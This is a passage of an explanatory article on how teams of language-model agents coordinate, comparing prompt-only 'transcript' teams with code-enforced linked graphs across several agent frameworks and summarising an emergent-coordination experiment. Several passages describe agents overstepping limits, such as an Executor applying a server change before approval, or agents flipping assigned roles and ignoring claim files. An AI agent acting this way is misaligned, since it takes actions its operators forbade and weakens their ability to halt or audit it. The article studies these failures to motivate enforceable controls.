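# Explicit and emergent coordination in multi-agent language model systems

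## What is the coordination structure of a team of language model agents?

A multi-agent language model system is a group of programs, each built around a large language model, that exchange text while working on the same task. Developers use such teams to write software, research questions and run business processes. The team needs rules for who does what, who receives messages from whom, and when the work is over. These rules can be written in the models' instructions, in ordinary program code, or split between the two.

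A language model only turns text into text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in code that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles the text, sends it to the model and reads the answer. If the answer contains a tool call (a structured request to run a function, such as a web search or a file edit), the harness runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents simply as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In the software kit described in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop ends when the model calls a designated final-output tool or replies without a tool call. Loops also commonly end because of an error or a cap on the number of turns. The model can act on the outside world only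 through the harness, so harness code can block actions such as file edits and payments.

An agent's context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, including instructions, the task, earlier messages and tool results. Its size is limited, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills up. This is one reason to use several agents. A subagent can use tens of thousands of tokens (fragments of words) on a search and return a summary of one or two thousand. However, OpenAI advises developers to get as much as they can from a single agent before adding a second.

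Each agent usually has a role prompt, a set of instructions about the part it plays. A message from one agent to another is text that a harness copies from the sender's output into the recipient's context. Many teams also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to the others. An OpenAI guide describes a manager agent that calls Spanish, French and Italian translation agents as tools and keeps control throughout. As an alternative, the guide describes the handoff, a one-way transfer from one agent to another. For example, a triage agent passes a customer's question about a late delivery, along with the conversation so far, to an orders agent, which then takes over.

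### The parts of a coordination structure

Malone and Crowston defined coordination as managing dependencies among activities, as *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) recounts. This definition covers both agents that send each other messages and agents that only read and change a shared file, but it leaves open what a designer has to specify. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists seven parts for a designer to specify, which together make up a team's coordination structure.

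The endpoints are the team's members, each with a name and a description of the input it expects and the output it should return. A model may return something else, so a program has to check the output and, if necessary, ask again. The permitted message flows form a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of endpoints and (*u*, *v*) in *E* means that *u* may send messages to *v*. If the graph changes during a run, the designer writes a sequence *G*₁, *G*₂, …, with one graph for each round. Decision authority specifies how each kind of decision is made, either by a named agent or by a rule such as a vote. Two teams can have the same graph but different decision authority. For example, three agents that all message one another may be equals that criticise each other's drafts, or one of them may assign the work and make the final decision.

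Synchronization determines whether agents act whenever a message arrives, all together in rounds, or each at its own pace. Aggregation is the rule that turns several outputs into one. Averaging lets independent errors cancel, while selecting a single answer can let an outlier through. Termination may depend on a maximum number of rounds, agreement within a set tolerance, or an outside limit such as a budget. Failure handling determines what the system does when an agent doesn't answer, returns malformed output, or keeps disagreeing. The system may retry, fall back on a default, continue without that agent, or abort. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov remark that designers typically leave failure handling implicit and ad hoc.

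Other authors use coarser schemes. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has two dimensions, the agents' profiles and their communication strategy, and van Duijn and colleagues adopt a scheme with five. Neither scheme treats termination or failure as a separate dimension, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to stop or resume a run.

A link is one pair in *E* and represents a permitted path for messages. The topology is the set of agents and links. A protocol is a topology together with the permitted order of messages and actions, so any rule that one message or action must come before another needs a protocol.

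The list deliberately leaves out data and tools. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov put these in a separate "information layer" so that they can vary a team's coordination while keeping its information the same, as they do in an experiment on prediction markets. That is sensible for their purpose, but the seven parts are not enough for safety rules, since an agent that already has a dangerous tool can use it without a message from anyone.

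Every team has a coordination structure in this sense, even if its designer never wrote one down. Coordination is explicit when the agents and links are objects that a program can list, inspect and act on. It is emergent when no program component represents or enforces it, and it results from the role prompts and what each agent happens to read.

### A Planner, a Reviewer and an Executor

Suppose a company wants agents to maintain its live payment server. A Planner proposes a change, a Reviewer judges it, and an Executor applies it. The Executor may not apply a change until the Reviewer approves it. A developer can build this team in two ways.

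In the transcript version, three agents with different role prompts share one transcript. A simple loop calls the three models in turn and appends whatever they write, so each agent reads everything. As a graph, all six directed links among the agents are always open. The approval rule, "Apply no change until the Reviewer has approved it", appears only in the prompts, and the loop has no code to enforce it. The Executor therefore has to judge from the transcript whether the Reviewer has approved. If the Reviewer writes "fine once the timeout is fixed", the Executor may take that for a yes. If the transcript grows too long, the harness may also replace it with a summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive summaries drop details whose importance only becomes clear later, and these can include a condition attached to an approval.

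*Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of coding agents, reports that most of the multi-agent systems it covers have no explicit representation of their shared state, so the agents reconstruct it from the conversation at each call. It names MetaGPT, a simulated software company, as one of these systems. MetaGPT does fix the order of work, with requirements first, then design, then code, so a team can be explicit in one part of its structure and implicit in another.

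In the linked version, a program holds three agent objects and two links, Planner to Reviewer and Reviewer to Executor. There is no link from Planner to Executor. The Reviewer must return a verdict in a fixed field, either "approve" or "reject", along with its reasons in prose. The program reads the field and ignores the prose. It opens the link to the Executor only if the field contains "approve", so the set of links starts as *E*₁ = {(Planner, Reviewer)} and becomes *E*₂ = {(Planner, Reviewer), (Reviewer, Executor)} on approval. Only the Executor has the tool that changes the server. If the Planner had it too, it could apply the change itself, even without a link to the Executor.

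| Part | Transcript version | Linked version |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Three role prompts; any text will do as output | Three agent objects; the Reviewer owes a verdict in a fixed field |
| Message flows | Everyone reads everything | Planner to Reviewer; Reviewer to Executor after approval |
| Decision authority | The prompts give the verdict to the Reviewer, but the Executor judges whether there was one | The verdict field decides |
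| Synchronization | The Executor waits because its prompt tells it to | The program does not call the Executor until the link opens |
| Aggregation | Each agent weighs the transcript as it reads it | None; one approved plan goes forward |
| Termination | An agent writes that the work is done | A rejection or the Executor's report ends the run |
| Failure handling | Whatever the agents improvise | A malformed verdict counts as no approval |

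In the linked version, the program guarantees the order of events but does not improve the Reviewer's judgment. If the Reviewer approves a bad change, the program will pass it along.

Teams with the same role names can also differ in that order. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) opens with a workflow that also has a Planner, a Reviewer and an Executor, plus an Orchestrator that writes the final summary. The Planner decides whether its plan needs review. If it does, a human Reviewer sends a critique to the Orchestrator. In either case the Planner sends the plan straight to the Executor, and review and execution may run at the same time. The critique affects the summary but doesn't delay execution. This design is reasonable for many tasks, but on a payment server the change could go live before the Reviewer has opened the file.

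Writers use the word "emergent" in different senses. van Duijn and colleagues reserve it for open-ended settings in which nobody assigns roles, so they would classify both versions above as role-based interaction. The transcript version is emergent coordination in the sense defined earlier, because its roles are assigned but nothing enforces them. Agents can also coordinate in ways that nobody has prompted or scaffolded. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that have to work together, records agents that split up a task, claimed separate ranges of code, or settled on one of two conflicting plans before they started. This behaviour was rare and appeared mainly in successful runs.

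### What explicit coordination does not imply

A team of agents can coordinate explicitly without central control. In Bollig and colleagues' system, a developer writes one global description of who sends what to whom, and a procedure called projection derives a separate local program for each agent. At run time, each agent follows its own program and exchanges messages through first-in, first-out queues, with no central controller. This requires some extra messages. When the Planner chooses whether to ask for a review, its program has to broadcast the choice, because the Orchestrator's program could not otherwise determine whether to wait for a critique. A team can also have central control without an explicit plan. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, a main model that uses subagents decides turn by turn what to start next, so one agent directs everything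 and the plan exists only in that agent's context.

Explicit coordination need not be fixed in advance either. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) presents a Claude Code feature, released in late May 2026, in which the model writes a script for the task after the user makes a request, and a separate runtime executes it. The script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results. The user can still read it and, depending on the permission settings, reject it before any subagent starts. Bollig and colleagues likewise let a planning model write the global description at run time.

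A third confusion is between declaring a rule and enforcing it. A rule is declared if a program can read it, and enforced if the program prevents violations. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a standard for connecting models to tools, explains in a post on tool labels that a tool can be marked "readOnlyHint: true" and still delete files. The specification therefore tells client software to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the post recommends sandboxes and network controls for anyone who needs a guarantee. Similarly, if a configuration file lists the two links in the Planner's team but the harness still shows the full transcript to all three agents, the developer has declared the linked version but is running the transcript version.

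A designer can also make these choices separately for different parts of one system. *GURU* (2026), a system for automating engineering and operations, has a shared blackboard where agents see new information and activate themselves when it concerns them. Constraint violations, safety checks, job failures and required handoffs instead travel from one agent to another on deterministic channels.

What people can do with a running team may depend on whether its coordination structure is in a program or only in prompts and conversation. With a program, an auditor who wants to know why a change went live might find a record of who sent what to whom and under which authority. Without one, the auditor might find only a conversation that several agents had read. Resuming a saved run might require restoring which agents were waiting for which others, and a transcript may not clearly record that. An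 operator who wants to halt the team before the Executor acts might be able to close a link in the program, but might otherwise have to add a sentence to the transcript and hope that the agents follow it. Proving that no change precedes its approval requires rules with a definite effect, which links in a program might provide but a sentence in a prompt might not.

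## How do agents coordinate when only roles and shared context guide them?

In the transcript version of the payment-server team, the Planner, Reviewer and Executor have only their role prompts and a shared conversation to guide them. The program around them copies text and picks the next speaker. *AutoGen* (2023), the paper that introduced Microsoft's framework of the same name, calls this arrangement a dynamic group chat. A manager program repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's response, and broadcasts it to everyone else.

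### The shared-transcript loop

Let *h*ₜ be the transcript before turn *t*, and let *r*ᵢ be the role prompt of agent *i*. When agent *i* gets the turn, its harness combines *r*ᵢ and *h*ₜ into a context. The model then samples an output *y*ₜ from *P*(*y* | *r*ᵢ, *h*ₜ), a probability distribution over possible texts. The program appends *y*ₜ to *h*ₜ to form *h*ₜ₊₁, then either stops or picks the next speaker and repeats the loop. Apart from what its tools show it, an agent's only source of information about the other agents' work is *h*ₜ.

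The simplest way to choose which agent speaks next is to have them take turns in a fixed order. In Microsoft's example for Agent Framework, its current software for building agents, a copywriter and a reviewer alternate as they work on a slogan for an electric car. The reviewer approves the second attempt, but the rotation isn't over, so the copywriter gets another turn and thanks the reviewer. An extra turn like this would matter more if it went to the Executor on a payment server.

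A model can also pick the next speaker. In Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, a page of AutoGen's documentation, the model reads the conversation and each agent's name and description. In AG2, a fork of AutoGen, the default prompt has the model choose the next role in a role play game. The prompt's wording seems to matter. In *AutoGen*'s pilot study on 12 complex tasks, a role-play prompt often led to more successes and fewer model calls than a prompt about the task alone.

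One of Microsoft's sample teams has a planning agent, a web search agent and a data analyst. A user asks which Miami Heat player scored the most points in one basketball season and how his rebounds changed between two later ones. The planner lists four subtasks, a selector gives the turn to the search agent and then to the analyst, and the planner reports that the player's rebounds rose by about 86%. The code sets only the stopping rule, which ends the run when a message contains "TERMINATE" or after 25 messages. It doesn't require searching to come before calculating, though the prompt tells the selector to make sure that the planner has assigned tasks before the other agents start.

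### What "wait for approval" does to the Executor

A language model produces text whenever a program calls it, so the Executor can't literally wait. If its prompt contains "Apply no change until the Reviewer has approved it" and the transcript contains no approval, the model will probably output a remark that it is waiting. The program appends the remark and moves on. At the Executor's next turn, the model processes the longer transcript and may or may not generate another such remark.

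The sentence works by changing *P*(*y* | *r*ᵢ, *h*ₜ). Developers train models to follow instructions, so the sentence makes a premature change less likely. But the rest of the context also affects the distribution, including a message from the Planner that customers can't pay and the fix is urgent. The probability of a premature change stays above zero, and if the model writes the tool call, the harness runs it. Suppose, for illustration, that this probability is 1% on each turn without an approval. Over 100 such turns, if they are independent, the chance of at least one premature change is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

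The basketball team shows a milder lapse. The search agent's role prompt allows only one search call at a time, and the agent follows this rule in Microsoft's first sample run. In the second run, the planner lists both remaining searches in a single message, and the search agent makes two calls at once. That is harmless with web searches, but a harness that relies on the prompt also couldn't prevent a premature change to a live server.

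Adding a little code doesn't necessarily help if the code has to interpret prose. A sample manager in Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation ends the conversation when the Reviewer's last message contains the word "approve", so "I do not approve" would also end it. For speaker selection, the AutoGen documentation suggests considering a coded function instead of the selecting model once developers are writing several conditions for each agent.

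### Role-play conversations

Role play was central to several early systems. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3*, reviews the best-known papers of 2023, starting with CAMEL. In CAMEL, one agent plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who carries them out. Their prompts include rules such as "Never flip roles". The agents sometimes flipped roles anyway, repeated instructions, gave vague answers or got stuck in loops. CAMEL's remedies were all additions to the prompts, and nothing in the program could stop the agents from flipping roles.

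ChatDev simulated a software company through conversations between pairs of agents, each made up of an instructor and an assistant. The pairs worked through design, then coding, then testing. The design let the agents briefly reverse roles, so the assistant could ask the instructor clarifying questions before committing to an answer. This was meant to reduce invented details. The program fixed the order of the phases and ended a conversation after ten rounds, or after two consecutive rounds without changes. Meiklejohn objects that when a pair failed to converge, it had no way to escalate the problem and the system stopped.

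AutoGen let developers put any number of agents in one conversation and choose the topology. Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository now carries a notice that the framework will get no new features and that new users should start with Agent Framework. According to ChatDev's project page, version 2.0 came out on January 7, 2026, and the simulated company is kept only on a maintenance branch. The new version is a general platform on which users configure agents and workflows without writing code.

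Group chat remains available, although AutoGen is no longer in active development. AG2 still documents it, and Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that group chat and several other patterns were stable and that all run on an explicit workflow graph. In one of these patterns, Magentic, a manager agent plans the task, assigns the work and revises the plan when the team stalls. The developer chooses the participants, sets limits on rounds, stalls and resets, and leaves the rest to the manager. The program can therefore inspect the graph, but a model still writes the plan that determines who does what next.

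### Handoffs

In a handoff, the active agent decides which agent takes over. OpenAI's Agents SDK presents each possible handoff to the model as a tool, according to its documentation page *Handoffs*. For example, a triage agent that can pass a customer to a refund agent has a tool named "transfer_to_refund_agent". When the model calls this tool, the harness makes the refund agent active and, by default, gives it the entire conversation so far. The SDK replaced Swarm, an earlier OpenAI research project (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Agents SDK*).

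Handoffs are partly explicit. The developer registers the destinations in code, and the model can only choose among them. If the payment team's Reviewer has a handoff to the Executor but the Planner doesn't, the Planner can't pass control to the Executor. But the Reviewer's model still decides when to hand off, and it could do so straight after criticising the change. The developer can have the model give a reason, which code can log, but giving a reason doesn't mean the change has been approved. OpenAI explains that the Python version of the software also lets a function switch a handoff on or off during a run, so a program could withhold it until a condition is met.

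OpenAI recommends mentioning handoffs in the agents' prompts because models respond more reliably when they are mentioned. The prompt therefore influences whether an agent hands off control at the right moment, even though registration determines which agents it can hand off to.

### Shared files and boards

Agents can also coordinate without addressing one another, by reading and changing something they share. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used this method to have a group of Claude agents build a C compiler. According to Anthropic's account of the project, each agent takes its own copy of a shared git repository (a store of files that keeps track of every version). An agent claims a task by adding a small text file to a shared directory of tasks in progress. If two agents try to claim the same task, git accepts only the first claim, and the other agent has to choose a different task. When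 an agent finishes, it merges the others' changes into its own copy, uploads the result and removes its claim.

InfoQ (2026) points out that no agent orchestrated the others, and each Claude decided for itself how to act. The agents also had to resolve conflicting edits on their own. Git can detect two conflicting claims, but it doesn't require an agent to hold a claim before editing the code, so agents could still duplicate work by ignoring the claims directory.

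A board can also supplement a conversation. *OpenMic* (2026), a system that writes stand-up comedy, runs on AutoGen's group chat but adds a blackboard with designated fields, so agents don't have to search a long transcript for important information. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes an experimental Claude Code feature that combines a shared task list, direct messages between agents and file locks.

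Some shared records need less coordination than others. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, connects this to the CALM theorem from distributed computing. According to the theorem, a program can run on several machines without coordination and still give consistent results if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information never forces it to withdraw an earlier conclusion. A notebook to which agents only add entries is monotonic, because the entries form the same collection in whatever order they arrive. But claiming a task is not monotonic, because "nobody has taken this task" stops being true as soon as another agent's file appears. This is why Carlini's agents needed git to settle conflicts.

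Meiklejohn's notebook example comes from a study by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents planned trips under many constraints. The notebook cut hallucination errors by 18%. With an orchestrator as well, the team produced acceptable plans in 25% of cases, compared with 7.5% for a single agent, although the two setups differed in several ways. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook worked without complex coordination mechanisms because it was append-only. That may well be true of the notebook's contents, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree. Two agents that read the notebook at different times see different entries, and their models may draw different conclusions.

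### Riedl's number-guessing experiment

Agents may also adapt to one another without sharing messages or files. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues had developed for people. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

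Agents can lose this game by all making the same reasonable choice. Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 64. If each guesses 6, the sum is 60, which is too low. If each then guesses 7, the sum is 70, which is too high, and the group can go back and forth like this indefinitely. To win, the agents can't all guess the same number. For example, six could guess 6 while four guess 7.

Riedl compared three prompts. The plain prompt contains an explanation of the game and an instruction to start with binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt adds a short description of a person, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt, named for the ability to reason about what others think, keeps the persona and adds a secondary instruction for the agent to consider what others might guess and what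 roles they might be playing, and to adjust its guess to complement theirs.

In the main experiment, 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played under each of three prompts. Ten was a hard group size because, in earlier trials with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

### How to measure more than the sum of the parts

Riedl asked whether a group's behaviour contains information that no individual's behaviour does. Information theorists call this synergy, and the exclusive-or rule is the simplest example. Two agents each flip a fair coin to choose 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if their choices differ.

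| First agent | Second agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only one agent's choice, whether the first's or the second's, still has a 50% chance of guessing the outcome. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures in bits how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Here each choice alone gives 0 bits about the outcome and both together give 1 bit, so the synergy is 1 bit. The opposite case is redundancy. If both agents always make the same choice and the outcome matches it, either choice alone gives the full bit.

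To apply this idea to the game, let *X*ₖ,ₜ be agent *k*'s guess in round *t* minus an equal share of the target, and let *V*ₜ be the group's total error in that round. Riedl's whole-minus-parts score is

*S*(*ℓ*) = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊ℓ) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊ℓ).

The first term measures how well the group's error now predicts its error *ℓ* rounds later, with *ℓ* = 1 in the main analysis. The sum adds up how well each agent's guess alone predicts that later error. If *V* follows the exclusive-or rule and keeps its value in the next round, the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the two agents are copies of each other, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive score indicates synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it.

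A second measure splits the information that two agents' current guesses provide about their joint next guesses into parts unique to each agent, a redundant part and a synergistic part. A third measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much they improve on the best pair among them.

Short games can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl recomputed the measures on shuffled data. The row shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves the round's sum but leaves no agent with a consistent role. The column shuffle reorders short blocks of rounds, which preserves who guessed what within a block but breaks the connection between a guess and later events. A score that depends on stable roles or on adaptation over time should fall under the corresponding shuffle. Riedl also subtracted linear time trends from the guesses and, in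 another check, compared the guesses with those of simulated agents that follow binary search and ignore the other agents.

### What Riedl found

With GPT-4.1, the success rate didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. The whole-minus-parts score was above its shuffled baseline under all three, but the evidence for this comes from pooling the groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Fisher's method, which combines the *p*-values into one test, gave a highly significant result, but it is sensitive to a few very small values. On the pairwise measure, 37% of groups were individually significant with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind instruction.

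The instruction changed how the groups behaved. Three agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only under this prompt, and more of these groups had agents with distinct, lasting tendencies. One agent, for example, reasoned that others would probably guess above and below it, so it stuck with the middle. However, three agents predicted the next error no better than the best pair among them, which falls short of the exclusive-or kind of teamwork. Riedl concludes that the agents mostly aligned themselves with the shared feedback, which made the group stable but its information redundant.

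Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success on its own, but groups that had both did better (*p* = 0.014 for the interaction). A test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by raising synergy fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. The percentages in the table are for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind prompts, in that order.

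| Model | Groups that won | Groups with differentiated agents | Pooled *p*, whole-minus-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% | 0.0002 |

The smallest model's agents were highly differentiated but seldom won, so having different roles is not enough. Every model did better with personas than with the plain prompt, though the smaller differences may be noise. Adding the instruction to think about others raised the success rate further only for Llama 70B, by two points, while Qwen3's rate fell by 13 points. In the main experiment, neither particular personas nor the diversity of the mix had a detectable effect on performance.

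Qwen3 also had a problem of its own. An agent would learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, conclude that the feedback was contradictory, and keep rereading the instructions without settling on a guess, even though it had often correctly noted that the others might have changed their guesses. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and reduced it by adding an instruction to repeat the last guess if an agent kept re-evaluating it. A program could have imposed a similar rule with a time limit and a default guess.

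The synergy results are the most fragile part of the study. To get usable estimates from short games, Riedl sorted every value into just two bins, roughly "high" and "low". With three bins, which groups show pairwise synergy depends on the baseline. Once time trends are removed, the plain and persona groups show synergy and the theory-of-mind groups don't. Compared with simulated binary-search agents, only the theory-of-mind groups show it (*p* = 0.025). Riedl considers the second test stricter, but a finding that reverses with the choice of baseline needs replication. The experiment also didn't test the theory-of-mind instruction without personas, so it can't separate the instruction's effect from the effect of combining the two.

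These results all come from one toy task and from models released in 2024 and 2025. A group is probably no better at the task than one agent, and Riedl doesn't claim otherwise, since an agent that guessed the sum directly could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine tries. Cursor's trial of a shared file for coding agents and an experiment on self-chosen roles give more direct evidence of how well such teams work.

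### Two meanings of "emergent"

Riedl treats emergence as a statistical property of a group's behavior, which an analyst can estimate from a record of the guesses. The transcript version of the payment team is emergent in a different sense, because no program component represents or enforces its coordination. Checking this requires reading the program. Riedl's groups are emergent in both senses, at least on the pooled tests. Their program collects guesses and returns feedback, but it contains nothing about who should guess high or low.

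Coordination that isn't written into the program doesn't always make agents' answers more informative together than separately. Three agents with a shared transcript might fall into the habit of adopting the first answer that anyone writes. No program specifies this habit, yet any one agent's answer is enough to predict the team's next answer. If that answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the three agents' answers together provide 1 bit of information about it, and so does each agent's answer alone. The whole-minus-parts score is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2 bits.

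The linked version of the payment team is not emergent in either sense, since the program contains the approval rule and the Reviewer's verdict alone determines whether the Executor runs. But suppose the company adds a second Reviewer, and the program applies the exclusive-or rule again by calling a third whenever the first two disagree. If each of the two approves half of all changes, independently of the other, neither verdict alone gives any information about whether the program will call the third Reviewer, but the two together determine it. The two verdicts therefore have one full bit of synergy, and the rule that produces it is a line of code that an operator can read, change or delete.

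## How are agents and their links made into explicit objects?

A developer can write the linked version of the payment-server team as a small piece of data. This Python code lists the agents, the links between them, the condition on each link, and each agent's tools.

```python
agents = ["Planner", "Reviewer", "Executor"]

links = {
    ("Planner", "Reviewer"): "always",
    ("Reviewer", "Executor"): "verdict is approve",
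}

tools = {
    "Planner": ["read_config"],
    "Reviewer": ["read_config"],
    "Executor": ["read_config", "change_server"],
}
```

A program can now answer questions about the team without calling a model. It can list the agents by reading the first line. It can find who may send messages to the Executor by collecting every *u* for which (*u*, Executor) is in *E*, which gives only the Reviewer. It can find every path from the Planner to the Executor by starting at the Planner and following every outgoing link from each agent it reaches, without visiting any agent twice on the same path. The only such path is Planner → Reviewer → Executor.

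A developer can turn this search into a test by deleting the Reviewer from the graph and searching again. If no path remains from the Planner to the Executor, the Planner's messages can reach the Executor only through the Reviewer. The linked version passes this test, but the transcript version fails because it links the Planner directly to the Executor. If a colleague later adds a direct link to the linked version, the test will fail before the agents run.

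However, the data only lists the links, so the program that runs the team still has to block messages that don't follow one. The search also doesn't check what the messages contain. The Reviewer could approve one plan and forward a different one, unless the program ties the approval to the exact text of the plan.

In the 1990s, Mary Shaw argued that software architects should treat connectors as objects in their own right. Programmers usually wrote the connections between components as procedure calls inside those components. If a connector is a separate object with its own rules, an engineer can check or replace it without going into the components' code. In the payment team, the approval condition likewise belongs to the link between Reviewer and Executor, not to either agent's prompt.

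Current frameworks use graphs of this kind. Depending on the framework, an edge may determine which agent runs next, which messages an agent receives, or which task has to be finished first.

### State graphs

LangGraph is a library for building agents from the company LangChain. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, a developer defines a state, which is a shared record with named fields, and a set of nodes, which are functions that read the state and return changes to it. A node may call a model or run ordinary code. Edges decide which node runs next. An edge can be fixed, or it can depend on a routing function that reads the state and returns the name of a node. (LangChain calls the fields "channels", but they are not links between agents.)

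A run advances in rounds called super-steps, an idea from Pregel, Google's system for processing large graphs. In the payment team's first round, the Planner's node calls its model and writes the "plan" field. In the second, the Reviewer's node reads the plan and writes the "verdict" field. The routing function then reads the verdict and returns either the Executor or the end of the run. Nodes that are active in the same round run in parallel, and each field has a rule, called a reducer, for merging their updates. By default a new value replaces the old one, but a different reducer could collect two Reviewers' comments in a list. The run ends when no node is active and no messages are in transit. It also stops with an error if it exceeds a limit, 10,007 rounds by default in recent versions, so a Planner and a Reviewer that never agree could make thousands of model calls before the run stops.

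LangGraph checks the graph for structural faults such as orphaned nodes before a run, but a graph that passes can still break the approval rule. A node returns only the fields it changes, and the others keep their values. Suppose the company lets the Executor send a failed change back to the Planner. The Planner writes a new plan, but the Reviewer's output is malformed, so its node returns comments without a verdict. The verdict field still contains "approve" from the first plan, so the routing function sends the new plan to the Executor. To prevent this, the developer has to clear the verdict whenever the plan changes.

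A node can also pick its own successor by returning a Command, an object that contains a state update and a destination. LangChain warns that LangGraph still follows any fixed edges from the same node. If the Reviewer has a fixed edge to the Executor and returns a Command that sends a rejected plan back to the Planner, the Planner and the Executor both run in the next round, and the Executor may apply the rejected plan. Developers can annotate a node with the destinations it may choose. LangChain describes this as telling LangGraph which edges to draw, so the annotation may not restrict the node's choice.

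Edges in LangGraph set the order in which nodes run, but they don't normally limit what a node can read, because every node they select receives the shared state. A node can also write to any field in that state. The path test therefore shows that the Executor never runs before the Reviewer has run, but not that the Executor reads only what the Reviewer passes on. The Send object is an exception because it gives the node it starts its own input. A developer could use it to start one Reviewer for each file in a change when the number of files isn't known in advance.

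Shared state is an old way to coordinate programs. In Linda, which David Gelernter described in 1985, processes add records to a common "tuple space" and read or remove records by describing their contents. A process adding a record doesn't name a recipient, and a process requesting one waits until a match appears. Only one process can remove a given record, so two workers can't take the same job. LangGraph also has a common store, but the edges in its graph determine which agents act.

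### Agents that exchange typed messages

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the nodes are called executors. Each has a unique identifier and handles specific message types, according to Microsoft's *Executors*. An edge carries messages from one executor to another and can have a condition based on the messages' contents.

When a developer builds the graph, the framework checks that connected executors have compatible message types, every executor is reachable from the start, and no edge is duplicated, according to Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution*. The payment company could put its approval rule into the types. The Planner would send a "Plan", and the Executor would accept only an "ApprovedPlan", which the Reviewer's code creates after a positive verdict. The type check should then catch a direct edge from Planner to Executor before the first run. It wouldn't catch a bug in the Reviewer's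 code that creates an ApprovedPlan after a rejection.

These workflows also run in rounds, and no round starts until every executor in the previous one has finished. If one branch has three quick steps and another has a single slow one, the quick branch has to wait after its first step. Microsoft suggests merging the three steps into one executor. This speeds up the run but removes two nodes from the graph, so a program that lists the team's steps will find one step instead of three.

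Microsoft states that a workflow given the same input always executes in the same order. When the graph includes models, this can be true only of the scheduling. If the Reviewer's model approves a plan in one run and rejects the same plan in the next, a conditional edge will send the two runs along different paths.

Communication by messages goes back to the actor model, which Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger introduced in 1973. An actor that receives a message can create new actors, set how it will handle its next message, and send messages to actors whose addresses it has. Actors don't share memory or wait for common rounds. Because an actor can only send messages to addresses it has, addresses work like links. Actors can pass addresses in messages, so the graph can change during a run, and a list of links made at the start may be out of date.

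In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), developers write the graph as a list of edges. In an example from Google's *Graph-based agent workflows*, one agent names a random city, an ordinary function looks up the time there, and another agent writes a sentence about it. Each node's output becomes the next node's input. Agents in these graphs run in single-turn mode by default. Google's *Build graph routes for agent workflows* explains that an agent that works from the conversation's history must come directly after the start. The same page describes a join node, which waits for all its predecessors and passes on each result under its predecessor's name. The payment team could use one to require verdicts from two Reviewers.

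ADK also lets developers write the order of work as ordinary code with loops and conditions. In Google's example of such a "dynamic workflow", the code runs two functions in sequence, but the declared graph has only one edge, from the start to the whole workflow. The code enforces the order, but a program that inspects the graph can't detect it.

Microsoft (2026) registers handoffs in code, much as OpenAI does. Its sample lets a triage agent hand off only to a billing agent or a technical agent. Microsoft writes that this prevents misrouting in the workflow "rather than in prompts", but the triage agent's model can still pick the wrong agent.

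### Limits on what each agent can read

A program can also control what enters each agent's context. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can attach a filter to a handoff. The filter is a function that takes the next agent's input, including the earlier conversation, and returns a filtered version. The payment company could use one to remove the Planner's pleas about urgency before the Executor reads the plan, but the Executor could still find the same pleas with a file-reading tool.

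In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) restricted the tools themselves. His system, the Perseverance Composition Engine, writes documents with three main agents. A Composer drafts text from source documents, a Corroborator checks the draft's claims against them, and a Critic judges whether the draft is complete and well argued. The Critic isn't supposed to see the sources, because a reader who knows the evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it.

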